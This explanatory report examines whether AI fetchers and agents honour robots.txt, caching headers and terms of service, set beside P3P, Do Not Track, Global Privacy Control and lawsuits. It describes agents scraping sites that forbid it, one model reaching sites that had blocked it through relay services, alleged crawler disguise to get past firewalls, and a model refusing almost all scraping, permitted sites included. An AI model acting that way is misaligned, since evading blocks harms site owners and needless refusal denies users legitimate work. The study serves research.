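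The results match the published policies, but they show only which fetchers read robots.txt. They don't show whether a fetcher would obey a ban, because both test sites allowed every crawler to fetch every page. Claude-User might read a ban and ignore it, though that would contradict Anthropic's statement that its bots honour robots.txt. A fetcher that never requests the file can't follow it unless another of the company's programs supplies a copy. Chen and colleagues write that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor" robots.txt. The test doesn't establish this, though it is probably right for OpenAI, given the company's own documentation.

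Claude-User kept its copy of robots.txt for 60 to 70 minutes, so a new ban could take about an hour to reach it. The robots.txt standard allows up to 24 hours.

The result for xAI is less certain because the researchers couldn't put a tag in the address of robots.txt, which is the same for every visitor. xAI's fetcher uses the names of ordinary browsers, so the researchers could have missed its request for the file among those from other visitors. The fetcher sent a median of six requests per question, from 7,774 internet addresses in total. In a random sample of 100 requests, 62 came through internet or phone providers instead of hosting companies. A site owner who wanted to ban this fetcher would not know what name to write in robots.txt, and blocking it by address would be nearly impossible.

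Chen and colleagues also tested ten consumer apps through ordinary free accounts. One app requested robots.txt before its first page and five did not. The logs were unclear for two, and the other two never fetched a page.

### Should a person's request exempt a fetcher?

OpenAI and Google both justify their exemptions by saying that a person started the fetch. This is reasonable when the person chose the page. The traveller does nothing wrong if she uses Chrome to open a page that robots.txt bars crawlers from fetching, and it would be strange if asking an assistant to open the same page were wrong. The standard sets rules for crawlers and, as Chen and colleagues note, does not mention user-triggered fetches.

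Some exempt programs are also useful. Google's list includes Read Aloud, which reads pages aloud to users who ask for it. If Read Aloud obeyed robots.txt, an owner who wanted to keep a page out of search engines would also stop a blind visitor from hearing it. The list also includes NotebookLM, a research tool that fetches pages whose addresses its users supply.

The argument is weaker when the software chooses the pages. A traveller who asks for "the cheapest train to Lyon" hasn't named a site, so the assistant must search for one, as a crawler would. Chen and colleagues cite a measurement in which a single question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. They also cite Cloudflare's figure that fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold on its network during 2025. A site owner may reasonably see this as automated traffic, even though a person asked the question.

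A page fetched for one person may also be used to answer another. When Chen and colleagues asked about a page from one account and then from another, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered the second question from the copy they had fetched for the first. This spares the site some traffic, but it weakens the comparison with a browser, because Chrome doesn't show one person's downloaded pages to other people.

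Google's exemption also covers Google-Agent, which is used by agents that run on Google's computers, navigate websites and perform actions for users. A site owner therefore can't rely on robots.txt to keep Google-Agent out of the checkout.

The exemption is hardest to defend when a site has named the fetcher. An owner who writes a group for ChatGPT-User has obviously thought about assistants, which may not be true of one who blocks every crawler with `*`. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed them by name. A reasonable compromise would be for fetchers to ignore general bans but follow any group that names them, though none of the policies in the table makes this distinction.

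Obeying puts a company's users at some disadvantage, since Claude may have to refuse a page that ChatGPT will read. The disadvantage is probably small so far, because relatively few sites disallow Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User. Search Engine Journal puts the share at 9% in Europe and 26% in North America. If more sites disallowed it, Anthropic would be under greater pressure to adopt the same exemption as its competitors.

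A site owner can still block a fetcher that ignores robots.txt if it gives its real name. TollBit (2026) points out that Google-Agent has a clear User-Agent string, published address ranges and a way to verify them, which is more than most AI companies offer. TollBit sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, so it benefits when publishers want more control over this traffic, but site owners can check these details. Google's openness makes its exemption from robots.txt less of a problem than xAI's use of browser names without any published policy.

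### Do fetchers respect limits on reuse?

Chen and colleagues also tested a usage limit that outsiders can check, which is rare. A website can attach a `Cache-Control` header to a page to state how long others may reuse a copy. `no-store` means that nobody should keep the page, `private` means that a copy should not be shared between users, and `no-cache` means that software should check with the site before reusing a copy. If a service answers a new question about the page without sending the site a request, it must have used a stored copy.

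The researchers gave a page different headers and asked about it again at intervals of up to 80 minutes:

| Service | `no-store` | `private` or `no-cache` |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reused for about 30 minutes | Reused for about 30 minutes |
| xAI | Reused throughout | Reused throughout |
| Anthropic, up to 15 October | Reused throughout | Reused throughout |
| Anthropic, from 17 October | Fetched again for every question | Reused throughout |

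OpenAI fetched pages again after half an hour whatever the header said, so it was following its own schedule. Anthropic began to obey `no-store` midway through the study. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that a company can start obeying an existing signal without a new protocol.

Anthropic's change did not carry over reliably to other people's websites. Among the public pages Chen and colleagues checked, Anthropic followed `no-store` on only 42% of those that used it. When a page set a time limit on stored copies, 76% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy older than the limit. Anthropic's behaviour was easier to measure than the other companies' because only its tool reports when it fetched a page.

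These copies could mislead the traveller. If the ticket site raised a fare from 72 to 95 euros, Anthropic's and xAI's services might keep quoting 72 for a day or more. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, but even after it had fetched the new version of a page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still used the old one.

The services also ignored `Retry-After`, a header that specifies how many seconds a client should wait after an error before trying again. The researchers set it to ten seconds, and no service waited that long and then retried. OpenAI retried too early after one kind of error and gave up after another, Anthropic didn't retry at all, and xAI sent its usual overlapping requests. Giving up doesn't harm the site, so this test counts more against xAI and OpenAI than against Anthropic.

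None of these tests would work for a ban on AI training, which leaves no trace in a site's logs.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Customers had complained that Perplexity still reached their pages after they had banned it in robots.txt and blocked its declared crawlers with a firewall. To test this, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had listed and banned all bots from them. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity what was on those domains, it gave detailed answers.

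According to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Perplexity kept changing its User-Agent and the networks its requests came from, and it ignored robots.txt or sometimes failed to fetch it. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the traffic it considered disguised.

Perplexity rejected the accusation. It said Cloudflare had wrongly blamed it for requests from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler and shouldn't be treated as one.

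The second argument is the exemption that OpenAI and Google also claim. It could justify ignoring robots.txt, which is only a request, but not changing names to get past a firewall that blocks the crawler. That more serious charge depends on whether the traffic was Perplexity's. Cloudflare can see requests to a large part of the web, but it had to infer who sent the unnamed ones, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. It also sells protection against bots, so it stood to gain from the accusation. The test on new domains is stronger evidence than the traffic figures, because hardly anyone else had a reason to visit those sites. But the test shows only that Perplexity obtained the pages, not whether it used its own software or another company's.

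### Agents told to scrape a site

A crawler's operator decides in advance whether the crawler will follow robots.txt. With an agent, the language model may make that decision after a user has told it to do something the site forbids. *SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested this on 1,895 popular English-language websites, classifying 1,626 as prohibiting scraping and the other 269 as not prohibiting it.

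Each of six models received an instruction to scrape a site's landing page and a tool for fetching web addresses, which it could use up to five times. It could look up robots.txt and the terms of service first. Loading any ordinary page from a site that prohibited scraping counted as a violation. The researchers repeated the test with eight prompts, from a plain request to a warning that the agent was legally required to comply. The table gives the share of prohibited sites that each model left alone under four of them:

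| | Plain request | Links to the rules | Full rules and legal warning | "Ignore" the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
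| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

The first column is the most relevant to everyday use because most users would write something like the plain request. Four of the six models were more cautious when told to ignore the rules than when the prompt didn't mention rules, presumably because the instruction drew attention to the rules.

Reading the rules often made little difference to whether models followed them. When the prompt linked to the rules, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but it left only 14.2% of the prohibited sites alone. Most models complied much more when the prompt contained the full text of the rules. However, most then stopped checking the live site, so they would probably not notice if a user pasted in false terms.

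GPT-5.2 also fetched pages from 409 sites through outside services that load a page and pass on its text. Some of those sites had initially blocked the agent. A site that blocks an agent's direct requests may therefore still supply the page to it through one of these services.

### What counts as a ban?

Terms of service account for most of the bans in this test:

| Where the site prohibits scraping | Number of sites |
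|---|---|
| Terms of service only | 1,024 |
| robots.txt only | 101 |
| Both | 501 |

On 63% of the sites that prohibited scraping, robots.txt contained no rule against it. Agents gave reasons for 535 of 1,260 sampled violations. In almost 70% of those 535, they said that robots.txt allowed the visit and disregarded the site's terms. In another 18.5%, they read the terms and wrongly concluded that scraping was allowed. Imperial and colleagues call both failures of legal interpretation, but the first is also a reason for site owners to put the rule where software looks for it, such as in robots.txt, and not only in a long legal document.

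The researchers also defined bans broadly. They counted terms that forbid copying or republishing content, even if the terms never mention automated access. They counted a robots.txt file as a ban if it blocked any named AI crawler, such as ClaudeBot. The agents in the test called themselves AcademicResearchBot. Under the robots.txt standard, rules for ClaudeBot don't apply to a bot with another name, so an agent could follow the file exactly and still be counted as violating a ban.

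Some of the links to the terms were also wrong. In three of the four example runs that Imperial and colleagues print, the links led to Microsoft's page on recycling, a list of congressional hearings, and a privacy notice. Claude scraped Microsoft's landing page anyway, then told the user that robots.txt allowed this and that the link to the terms was wrong. The visit counted as a violation. The figures for prompts with links therefore probably overstate the violations, although bad links can't explain the results for the plain request.

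All six models are fairly old, and newer ones from the same makers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, may behave differently. Each run was a single short task, so the results may not apply to an agent that visits many sites over several hours.

### Refusing too much

An agent that refused every request would comply perfectly, so Imperial and colleagues also measured refusals on the 269 sites that did not prohibit scraping. The difference between an agent's refusal rates on sites that prohibit scraping and sites that do not shows how well it distinguishes them.

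| | Refused on prohibited sites | Refused on other sites | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, rules in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 points |
| Gemini, rules in the prompt | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| People, full rules and legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |
| People, plain request | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |

Claude's 99.7%, apparently the best result in the study, came from refusing almost everything once the user told it to ignore the sites' rules, whatever those rules said. When it saw the rules without that instruction, it was much better than people at telling the two kinds of site apart.

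The 180 human participants were cautious but not very accurate. Each saw 15 sites and decided whether to press a "scrape" button, which displayed a saved copy of the page. They were paid a flat rate and lost nothing by refusing, so someone whose employer wanted the data might well have pressed the button more often. Imperial and colleagues describe people's compliance as "comparable" to that of AI agents, which is fair when the prompt includes a strong legal warning. With a plain request, however, people refused on about half of the prohibited sites, while most models refused on almost none.

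### Why the rates can't be compared

It is tempting to line these figures up and conclude that one kind of software obeys 99.9% of the time and another less than 5%. But each study counts something different. Suppose the ticket site bans all automated visitors from every page, and a fetcher reads robots.txt once and then loads four pages within the hour. Its behaviour would get these results:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
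|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Share of requests that are for robots.txt | 20% compliance |
| Chen and colleagues | Share of page requests that follow a request for robots.txt within the hour | 100% |
| Search Engine Journal | Sites where the bot reached a forbidden page | One more site |
| Imperial and colleagues | Whether the agent loaded any ordinary page | Violation |

If the fetcher loaded 400 pages instead of four, its score under Kim and colleagues' measure would fall to about 0.2%, and the other three results would stay the same. The count by site also depends on how many sites a bot visits and how long it is observed. A single forbidden request adds a site to the count, even if the bot obeyed the rules on a thousand other visits there.

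The studies also cover different software. Kim and colleagues could score only bots that gave a recognisable name, so they mostly left out software that pretended to be a browser. This probably makes crawlers in general look more obedient than they are. Impostors make individual bots look less obedient, because a scraper that calls itself ChatGPT-User adds its violations to OpenAI's record. The tags that Chen and colleagues put in their addresses avoid both problems, but only for services that a researcher can ask a question, which excludes crawlers that collect training data in secret.

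## Why did P3P and Do Not Track fail, and what did Global Privacy Control change?

Like companies that run crawlers, websites have received machine-readable requests they could ignore. Browsers and websites have exchanged statements about privacy since 2002, under three main schemes. With P3P, websites described what they did with people's data. With Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, people used their browsers to tell websites what they didn't want. P3P and Do Not Track failed. Global Privacy Control has legal force in several US states, but only about half of the websites that researchers can test respond to it correctly.

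### P3P and Internet Explorer's cookie filter

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a W3C standard from 2002, let a website publish its privacy policy in a format browsers could read. A browser could compare the policy with its user's settings and block cookies if the two didn't match. A *cookie* is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser, often to recognise the same person later. A *third-party cookie* comes from another company whose content appears on the page, such as an advertising network.

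A site could also send a *compact policy*, a short list of codes that arrived in an HTTP header along with the cookie. The ticket site might have sent this one:

```
P3P: CP="CAO CUR OUR STP PUR"
```

| Code | What the site states |
|---|---|
| `CAO` | You can see your contact details and some of the other data we hold |
| `CUR` | We use the data to provide the service you asked for |
| `OUR` | Only companies that help us provide it receive the data |
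| `STP` | We keep the data only as long as that takes |
| `PUR` | The data concerns your purchases |

A site that collects identifiable data needs at least one code from each of these five groups. Each code discloses a practice, so leaving one out amounts to denying that practice. For example, a policy with no code for a type of data implies that the site doesn't collect it.

Versions 6 to 8 of Internet Explorer used compact policies to filter cookies. The default setting was meant to stop third parties from collecting identifiable data without giving people a choice. But the browser only checked the policies for objectionable combinations of codes. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check whether any codes were missing.

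| What a third party sent with its cookie | Internet Explorer's default response |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Block |
| Codes admitting that it used identifiable data and offered no choice | Block |
| `AMZN`, which is not a P3P code | Accept |

Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected P3P compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, or 34%. Internet Explorer would have accepted about 98% of the faulty policies. Of the 100 most popular websites, 48 had compact policies, and 21 of those contained errors. There were also errors in 134 of the 391 policies on sites certified by TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals. Facebook's entire compact policy in 2009 was the word `HONK`, and Amazon's in 2010 was `AMZN`.

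Some of these errors were accidental, such as typing `OPT` for `OTP`. The 34% figure also overstates the number of separate decisions, because one host, Tripod, accounted for 23% of the faulty policies. However, thousands of sites had copied their codes from advice on how to get past the filter. Microsoft's support site recommended `CAO PSA OUR`, which lacks two of the five required groups, to developers whose pages had stopped working. Internet Explorer was treating some of those sites' own content as third-party content. Leon and colleagues found the recommended policy 2,756 times.

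Another 4,360 sites used a policy from a blog post that promised to make a cookie "survive any privacy setting". The policy contained no formal errors, so the 34% doesn't include these sites. The researchers searched 30 of them for ordinary privacy policies. They found none on 15, and none of the policies on the other 15 matched the codes. The true share of misleading policies was therefore probably well above a third.

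A stricter browser could have rejected `HONK`, but it couldn't have told whether a well-formed policy was true, so that job fell to regulators. Officials from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding. Leon and colleagues thought that the US Federal Trade Commission could act against false policies, but it had not done so by 2010. Sites risked very little by sending nonsense, which let them keep cookies they could have lost by admitting to tracking people.

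### Do Not Track

Under P3P, websites sent their privacy policies to the browser, whereas under Do Not Track, the browser sent the user's preference to websites. The browser added a header, `DNT: 1`, to each request from a user who didn't want to be tracked. `DNT: 0` meant that the user allowed tracking, and no header meant that the user had expressed no preference.

People disagreed about what a website should do when it received a Do Not Track value of 1. Privacy advocates generally wanted companies to collect less data, while many advertisers wanted only to stop using the data to target ads. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across several contexts, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. A context is everything that one party controls. The ticket site would not be tracking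 the traveller if it recorded all her searches on its own pages, but an advertising network would be if it combined those searches with her visits to an unrelated hotel site. If one company openly owned both sites, they would count as a single context, so the definition favoured companies with many websites.

Even a perfect definition would not have obliged sites to honor the user's preference, because the standard explicitly sets no requirements for complying with it. A separate document, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), describes practices that a server "may claim" to follow. Sites could publish a file stating whether they tracked visitors and which set of rules they followed, but they could also ignore the header.

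The worst fight was over a default setting. According to PPC Land's *Explaining DNT*, Microsoft turned the Do Not Track header on in the express setup for Internet Explorer 10. In September 2012 Roy Fielding, an editor of the Do Not Track standard, changed the Apache web server to ignore the header from that browser. The Apache project disabled his change a month later, and Microsoft reversed its default in 2015.

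Fielding's side argued that the header should reflect a deliberate choice. If a browser sends `DNT: 1` for everyone, a website can't tell who minds being tracked. This is reasonable, but few people change their browser's privacy settings, so a signal that is off by default will miss many who would want it. Advertisers also had an interest in keeping the number of senders small.

W3C closed the Do Not Track working group on 17 January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard or planned to. Two months later, Apple removed the setting from Safari. Few people turned it on, so the header it sent made their browsers easier to tell apart and could help websites track the people who had asked not to be tracked. Mozilla later removed the setting from Firefox.

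### The same bit with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is sent in almost the same way as Do Not Track. The browser adds `Sec-GPC: 1` to its requests and sets a matching value that scripts on the page can read. But its meaning is narrower. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) describes the signal as an instruction to a site not to sell the user's data, share it with third parties or use it to target advertising elsewhere. The ticket site may still study the traveller's searches itself. Under California law, it may also pass them to a service provider whose contract bars the provider from using them for its own business.

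The California attorney general confirmed in 2021 that businesses must treat the GPC signal as a valid request to opt out. California's law covers larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. Sources differ on how many states have similar rules. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) lists four that require businesses to respect GPC, while Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation* counts ten that would require GPC or a similar mechanism by the end of 2025.

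California's rules also settle several questions that Do Not Track left open. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) sets them out along with planned changes:

- The software that sends the signal must explain its effect to the public, but a website can't demand further information before obeying.
- If the signal contradicts a setting in the user's account, the signal wins unless the user then agrees to the sale.
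- If a known customer later visits without the signal, the site can't treat its absence as consent.
- The site must display whether it has processed the opt-out.

Sites have had to display this confirmation since January 2026. Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, complains that many display it so confusingly that he wonders whether the confusion is deliberate.

### Fines and compliance

California has made companies pay for ignoring opt-outs. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 and Disney paid $2.75 million, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. The car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million and the clothing company Filson $218,000, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California Opt-Out Fines*. Such cases often involve several violations, so these sums aren't penalties for ignoring GPC alone.

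Many sites use a short string of text to tell advertisers whether a visitor has opted out. To measure compliance, researchers turn GPC on, load a page and check whether the string changes.

| Study | Date of test | What counted as compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausladen and colleagues | December 2023 | All of the site's privacy strings show an opt-out | 44% of 3,226 sites |
| Hausladen and colleagues | April 2024 | Same | 45% of 3,566 sites |
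| Aziz and Wilson | August 2025 | The older industry string shows an opt-out | 46.6% of 1,310 sites |
| Aziz and Wilson | August 2025 | The newer industry string shows an opt-out | 47.2% of 1,092 sites |

A correct string doesn't prove that the site has stopped selling data. The tests also leave out most sites that appear to sell or share data. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* that only about a third of these sites used any such string.

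Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, also checked whether the strings reached the companies meant to read them. They report that 82.7% of advertisers never received one, and conclude that these companies are unlikely to honour an opt-out. That may be too pessimistic, because the browser also sends the GPC header directly to advertisers, and outsiders can't see whether their servers act on it. Still, when visitors opted out by GPC or another method, only 5–7% of sites stopped loading tracking pixels (tiny images that report a visit), while 57–64% loaded fewer. Opting out through a site's own consent software worked better than GPC, which undermines GPC's purpose of letting people opt out once for all sites.

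*Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (The Markup, 2026) reports on a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites by the company webXray. The audit found that the largest advertising companies often kept tracking visitors despite the signal: Google in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google replied that the audit was based on a misunderstanding of its products. Microsoft said that it does opt users out of sharing data for personalised ads and that some of its cookies are needed for other purposes.

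The companies have a point, because setting a cookie is not the same as selling data. WebXray also sells its tool to lawyers looking for violations. But its finding that Meta's trackers apparently never check for the signal is harder to dismiss. Meta didn't immediately respond to The Markup.

### California's browser law

From 1 January 2027, California will require every browser to offer an opt-out signal that users can easily find and turn on. The law, California Civil Code section 1798.136, doesn't require browsers to turn the signal on by default. It also protects browser makers from liability if a website ignores the signal.

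On 4 December 2026, California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026), opened a formal consultation on rule changes that would name GPC explicitly and require businesses to honour a signal before loading the trackers they use to sell or share data. The agency will accept comments until 20 January, so browsers will have to offer the signal before these rules are final. The browser requirement should let many more people send GPC, but it doesn't directly address sites that ignore it.

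### Which differences mattered?

| | P3P | Do Not Track | GPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear meaning | Detailed codes, often misused | Disputed, and compliance defined separately | Tied to "sale" and "sharing" in law |
| Proof of the sender's choice | Not applicable; the site described itself | Deliberate choice required, but no proof | No proof, but the law tells sites to accept the signal |
| Can outsiders see a violation? | They could see bad codes, but rarely false ones | They could see cookies, but had no agreed standard | They can see strings and cookies, but not sales |
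| Penalty | Possible in theory | None in the standard | Fines and settlements |

Of the possible explanations, legal force has the strongest evidence. GPC's header contains no more proof of a deliberate choice than Do Not Track's did, yet companies have paid for ignoring opt-outs and about half of testable sites respond to the signal. This also suggests that the fight over Internet Explorer 10 was not the main reason Do Not Track failed, since a law can specify which signals websites must treat as valid. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legal force, though, because GPC also has a narrower meaning and arrived after public attitudes and privacy laws had changed.

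Clear definitions probably help, since a regulator can't easily punish a company for breaking an undefined rule, but they weren't enough for P3P, which precisely defined dozens of codes and still failed. Visibility wasn't enough either. Anyone with a crawler could find policies like `HONK`, but they lasted for years because sites faced no consequences for sending them.

The effect of the fines is less clear. Compliance on the newer industry string rose from 15% in April 2024 to 47.2% in August 2025, according to the two studies, though they used different samples. An earlier study by Aziz and Wilson had already found 50% compliance on the older string, so that figure has not improved. A company may reasonably guess that regulators will never take action against it. WebXray estimates that fining every site in its audit could bring in billions of dollars, whereas the settlements above total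 less than six million.

### Do AI agents face the same problem?

When agents declare their own purpose, as in schemes such as terms.txt, a crawler can benefit from hiding that it collects training data, just as sites using P3P benefited from hiding from Internet Explorer that they tracked people. Signing the declarations would show who made them, but that wouldn't be enough to prevent false ones, since sites sent false P3P codes under their own domain names.

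A site's refusal of AI training is more like Do Not Track, because it asks a company to give up something valuable. An AI company could also object to the refusals that Cloudflare adds to robots.txt files by default, much as Fielding's side objected when Internet Explorer 10 turned on Do Not Track by default. Privacy law doesn't settle whether copyright or computer-access law gives such refusals any force.

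The analogy is weaker for detection. WebXray could check thousands of websites for cookies without access to their internal systems, but AI training leaves no such visible trace. To enforce a law like California's, inspectors would therefore need access to training records. Without it, they would mainly catch companies that admit what they do. However, a few large companies train most of the widely used models, so a regulator would have far fewer firms to inspect than in online advertising. Access rules don't have this detection problem because a site can enforce them itself.

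Agents also raise a question that never arose under the privacy schemes, which is whether software sends its user's signal. California's law defines a browser as an interactive application that consumers use to find and navigate websites. That definition probably covers a browser with a built-in AI assistant, but it fits less well with an agent that visits the ticket site from a company's servers and shows the traveller only the result. If she has already opted out while logged in, the site can't treat the lack of a signal from her agent as consent. But the site may ask again whether she agrees to the sale of her data, and an agent trying to get past the pop-up might click "yes".

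## What happens to an operator that ignores a signal?

California requires many businesses to obey Global Privacy Control. Site owners in the United States have no comparable law for robots.txt, so they have sued under federal laws against hacking and breaking digital locks. Those claims have mostly failed so far. European copyright law gives a refusal legal effect only if it is machine-readable. Site owners can also block an operator's software or charge the operator for access without waiting for a court.

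### Is robots.txt a digital lock?

Ziff Davis, a publisher that owns CNET, Mashable and IGN, is suing OpenAI for copying its articles. One of its claims was that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, had scraped its sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. If robots.txt were such a measure, getting around it could be illegal even if a court found the copying lawful.

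*Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025 for two reasons. First, robots.txt does not control access under the statute, which requires that visitors apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to get in, such as by entering a password. A crawler can load a page without doing anything about robots.txt, so Judge Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Second, he held that circumvention means disabling a measure, as a hacker or codebreaker does, and that disregarding a request is not enough.

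By then, Ziff Davis had asked to file a more detailed complaint. It alleged that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to use robots.txt, found that obeying the file hindered its own work, and reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. The judge had to assume these allegations were true at this stage and has made no finding about them. Stein's second *Opinion & Order* (2025), issued three days after the first, denied the request because the new complaint would also fail, since even on Ziff Davis's account the file kept out only bots whose makers chose to obey it.

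Robots.txt can work as a barrier when someone else's software enforces it. Ziff Davis cited a 2007 case about the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, where a robots.txt file prevented people from viewing an archived site. The court treated the file as a technological measure but warned against applying its finding to robots.txt in general. By Stein's reasoning, the ticket site would have a better claim if its server required a login or a valid token before showing the fares.

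Stein also dismissed a claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself, because federal copyright law overrides equivalent state-law claims. The main claims, that OpenAI infringed copyright by training on the articles and reproducing them, were not part of the motion and continue. The Authors Alliance reported in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026) that the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending. OpenAI could therefore still have to pay for copying the articles, even though ignoring robots.txt did not break the rule on digital locks.

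### Whose permission does a shopping agent need?

Suppose the traveller has an account at the ticket site and wants her agent to use it, but the site's owner wants agents to stay out. Amazon and Perplexity have been in a dispute over almost the same situation. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

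Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's accounts while the case continued. Judge Maxine Chesney found that the user's permission did not replace Amazon's, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains.

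The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order on 4 August. It did so without really deciding whose permission counts. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that the person accessing Amazon's computers was the user. That conclusion depends on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes:

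1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The browser follows them, and any new request to Amazon again comes from the user's computer.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and reasoned that Perplexity didn't need Amazon's authorisation because it had not accessed Amazon's computers. California's law also covers someone who *causes* access, but the judges held that Amazon's claim under it would probably fail for the same reason. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for choosing a browser with an AI assistant.

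Amazon objected that the August ruling had weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon can still try to win.

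The ruling is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. So Amazon might close the account of a customer who uses Comet, or sue her. In the same article, law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could face serious legal trouble for breaking terms they never read, but he also asks why the law shouldn't back a site owner who has clearly refused access.

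Where the software runs matters a great deal under this ruling. If the first agent works inside the traveller's browser, it resembles Comet. The second agent runs on another company's servers and contacts the ticket site directly, as Google-Agent does, and Ropes & Gray warn that a court might treat that design differently. The distinction is awkward because the two agents could load the same pages, buy the same ticket and ignore the same refusal.

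Site owners have had more success with contracts. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held that the data company hiQ had probably not broken the CFAA by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. However, a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Agreement is fairly easy to prove against someone who opened an account, but much harder to prove against an operator whose crawler loaded a public page and never loaded the terms.

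### Europe gives refusals legal effect

In the European Union, a signal can decide whether copying is lawful. Article 4 of Directive 2019/790 lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Under Article 4(3), this exception doesn't apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. An operator that copies a work for mining despite a valid reservation infringes copyright unless it has a licence or another exception applies.

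If the ticket site's owner has not reserved the rights to the fares pages, European law generally lets an AI company mine them, even though the owner's preference would be "unknown" under the AIPREF draft.

Article 3 has a separate exception for scientific research, which covers universities and other research organisations. Rightholders can't opt out of it.

The leading case on reservations concerns LAION, a German non-profit that published a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a description. A photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued because in 2021 LAION had downloaded a preview of one of his photographs from a stock agency's website. LAION used software to check whether the picture matched its description, then kept the link and description but not the picture. The agency's terms, written in ordinary prose, banned "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

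Kneschke lost in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. The Hamburg appeal court held that both exceptions covered the download. Under German law, a reservation for online works counts only if it is machine-readable. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reports that Kneschke hadn't shown that the agency's prose met this requirement in the second half of 2021. The appeal court required that software be able to interpret the reservation well enough to skip the work automatically, not just load the text.

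Other courts have come to different conclusions, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by Paul Keller:

| Court | When | Can a ban in ordinary prose count? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court | September 2024 | Probably, because language models can process it |
| Amsterdam District Court | Late 2024 | Only if automated systems can detect and process it in practice |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | Yes, if it is in a policy on a public web page |
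| Hamburg appeal court | December 2025 | Not shown for 2021 |

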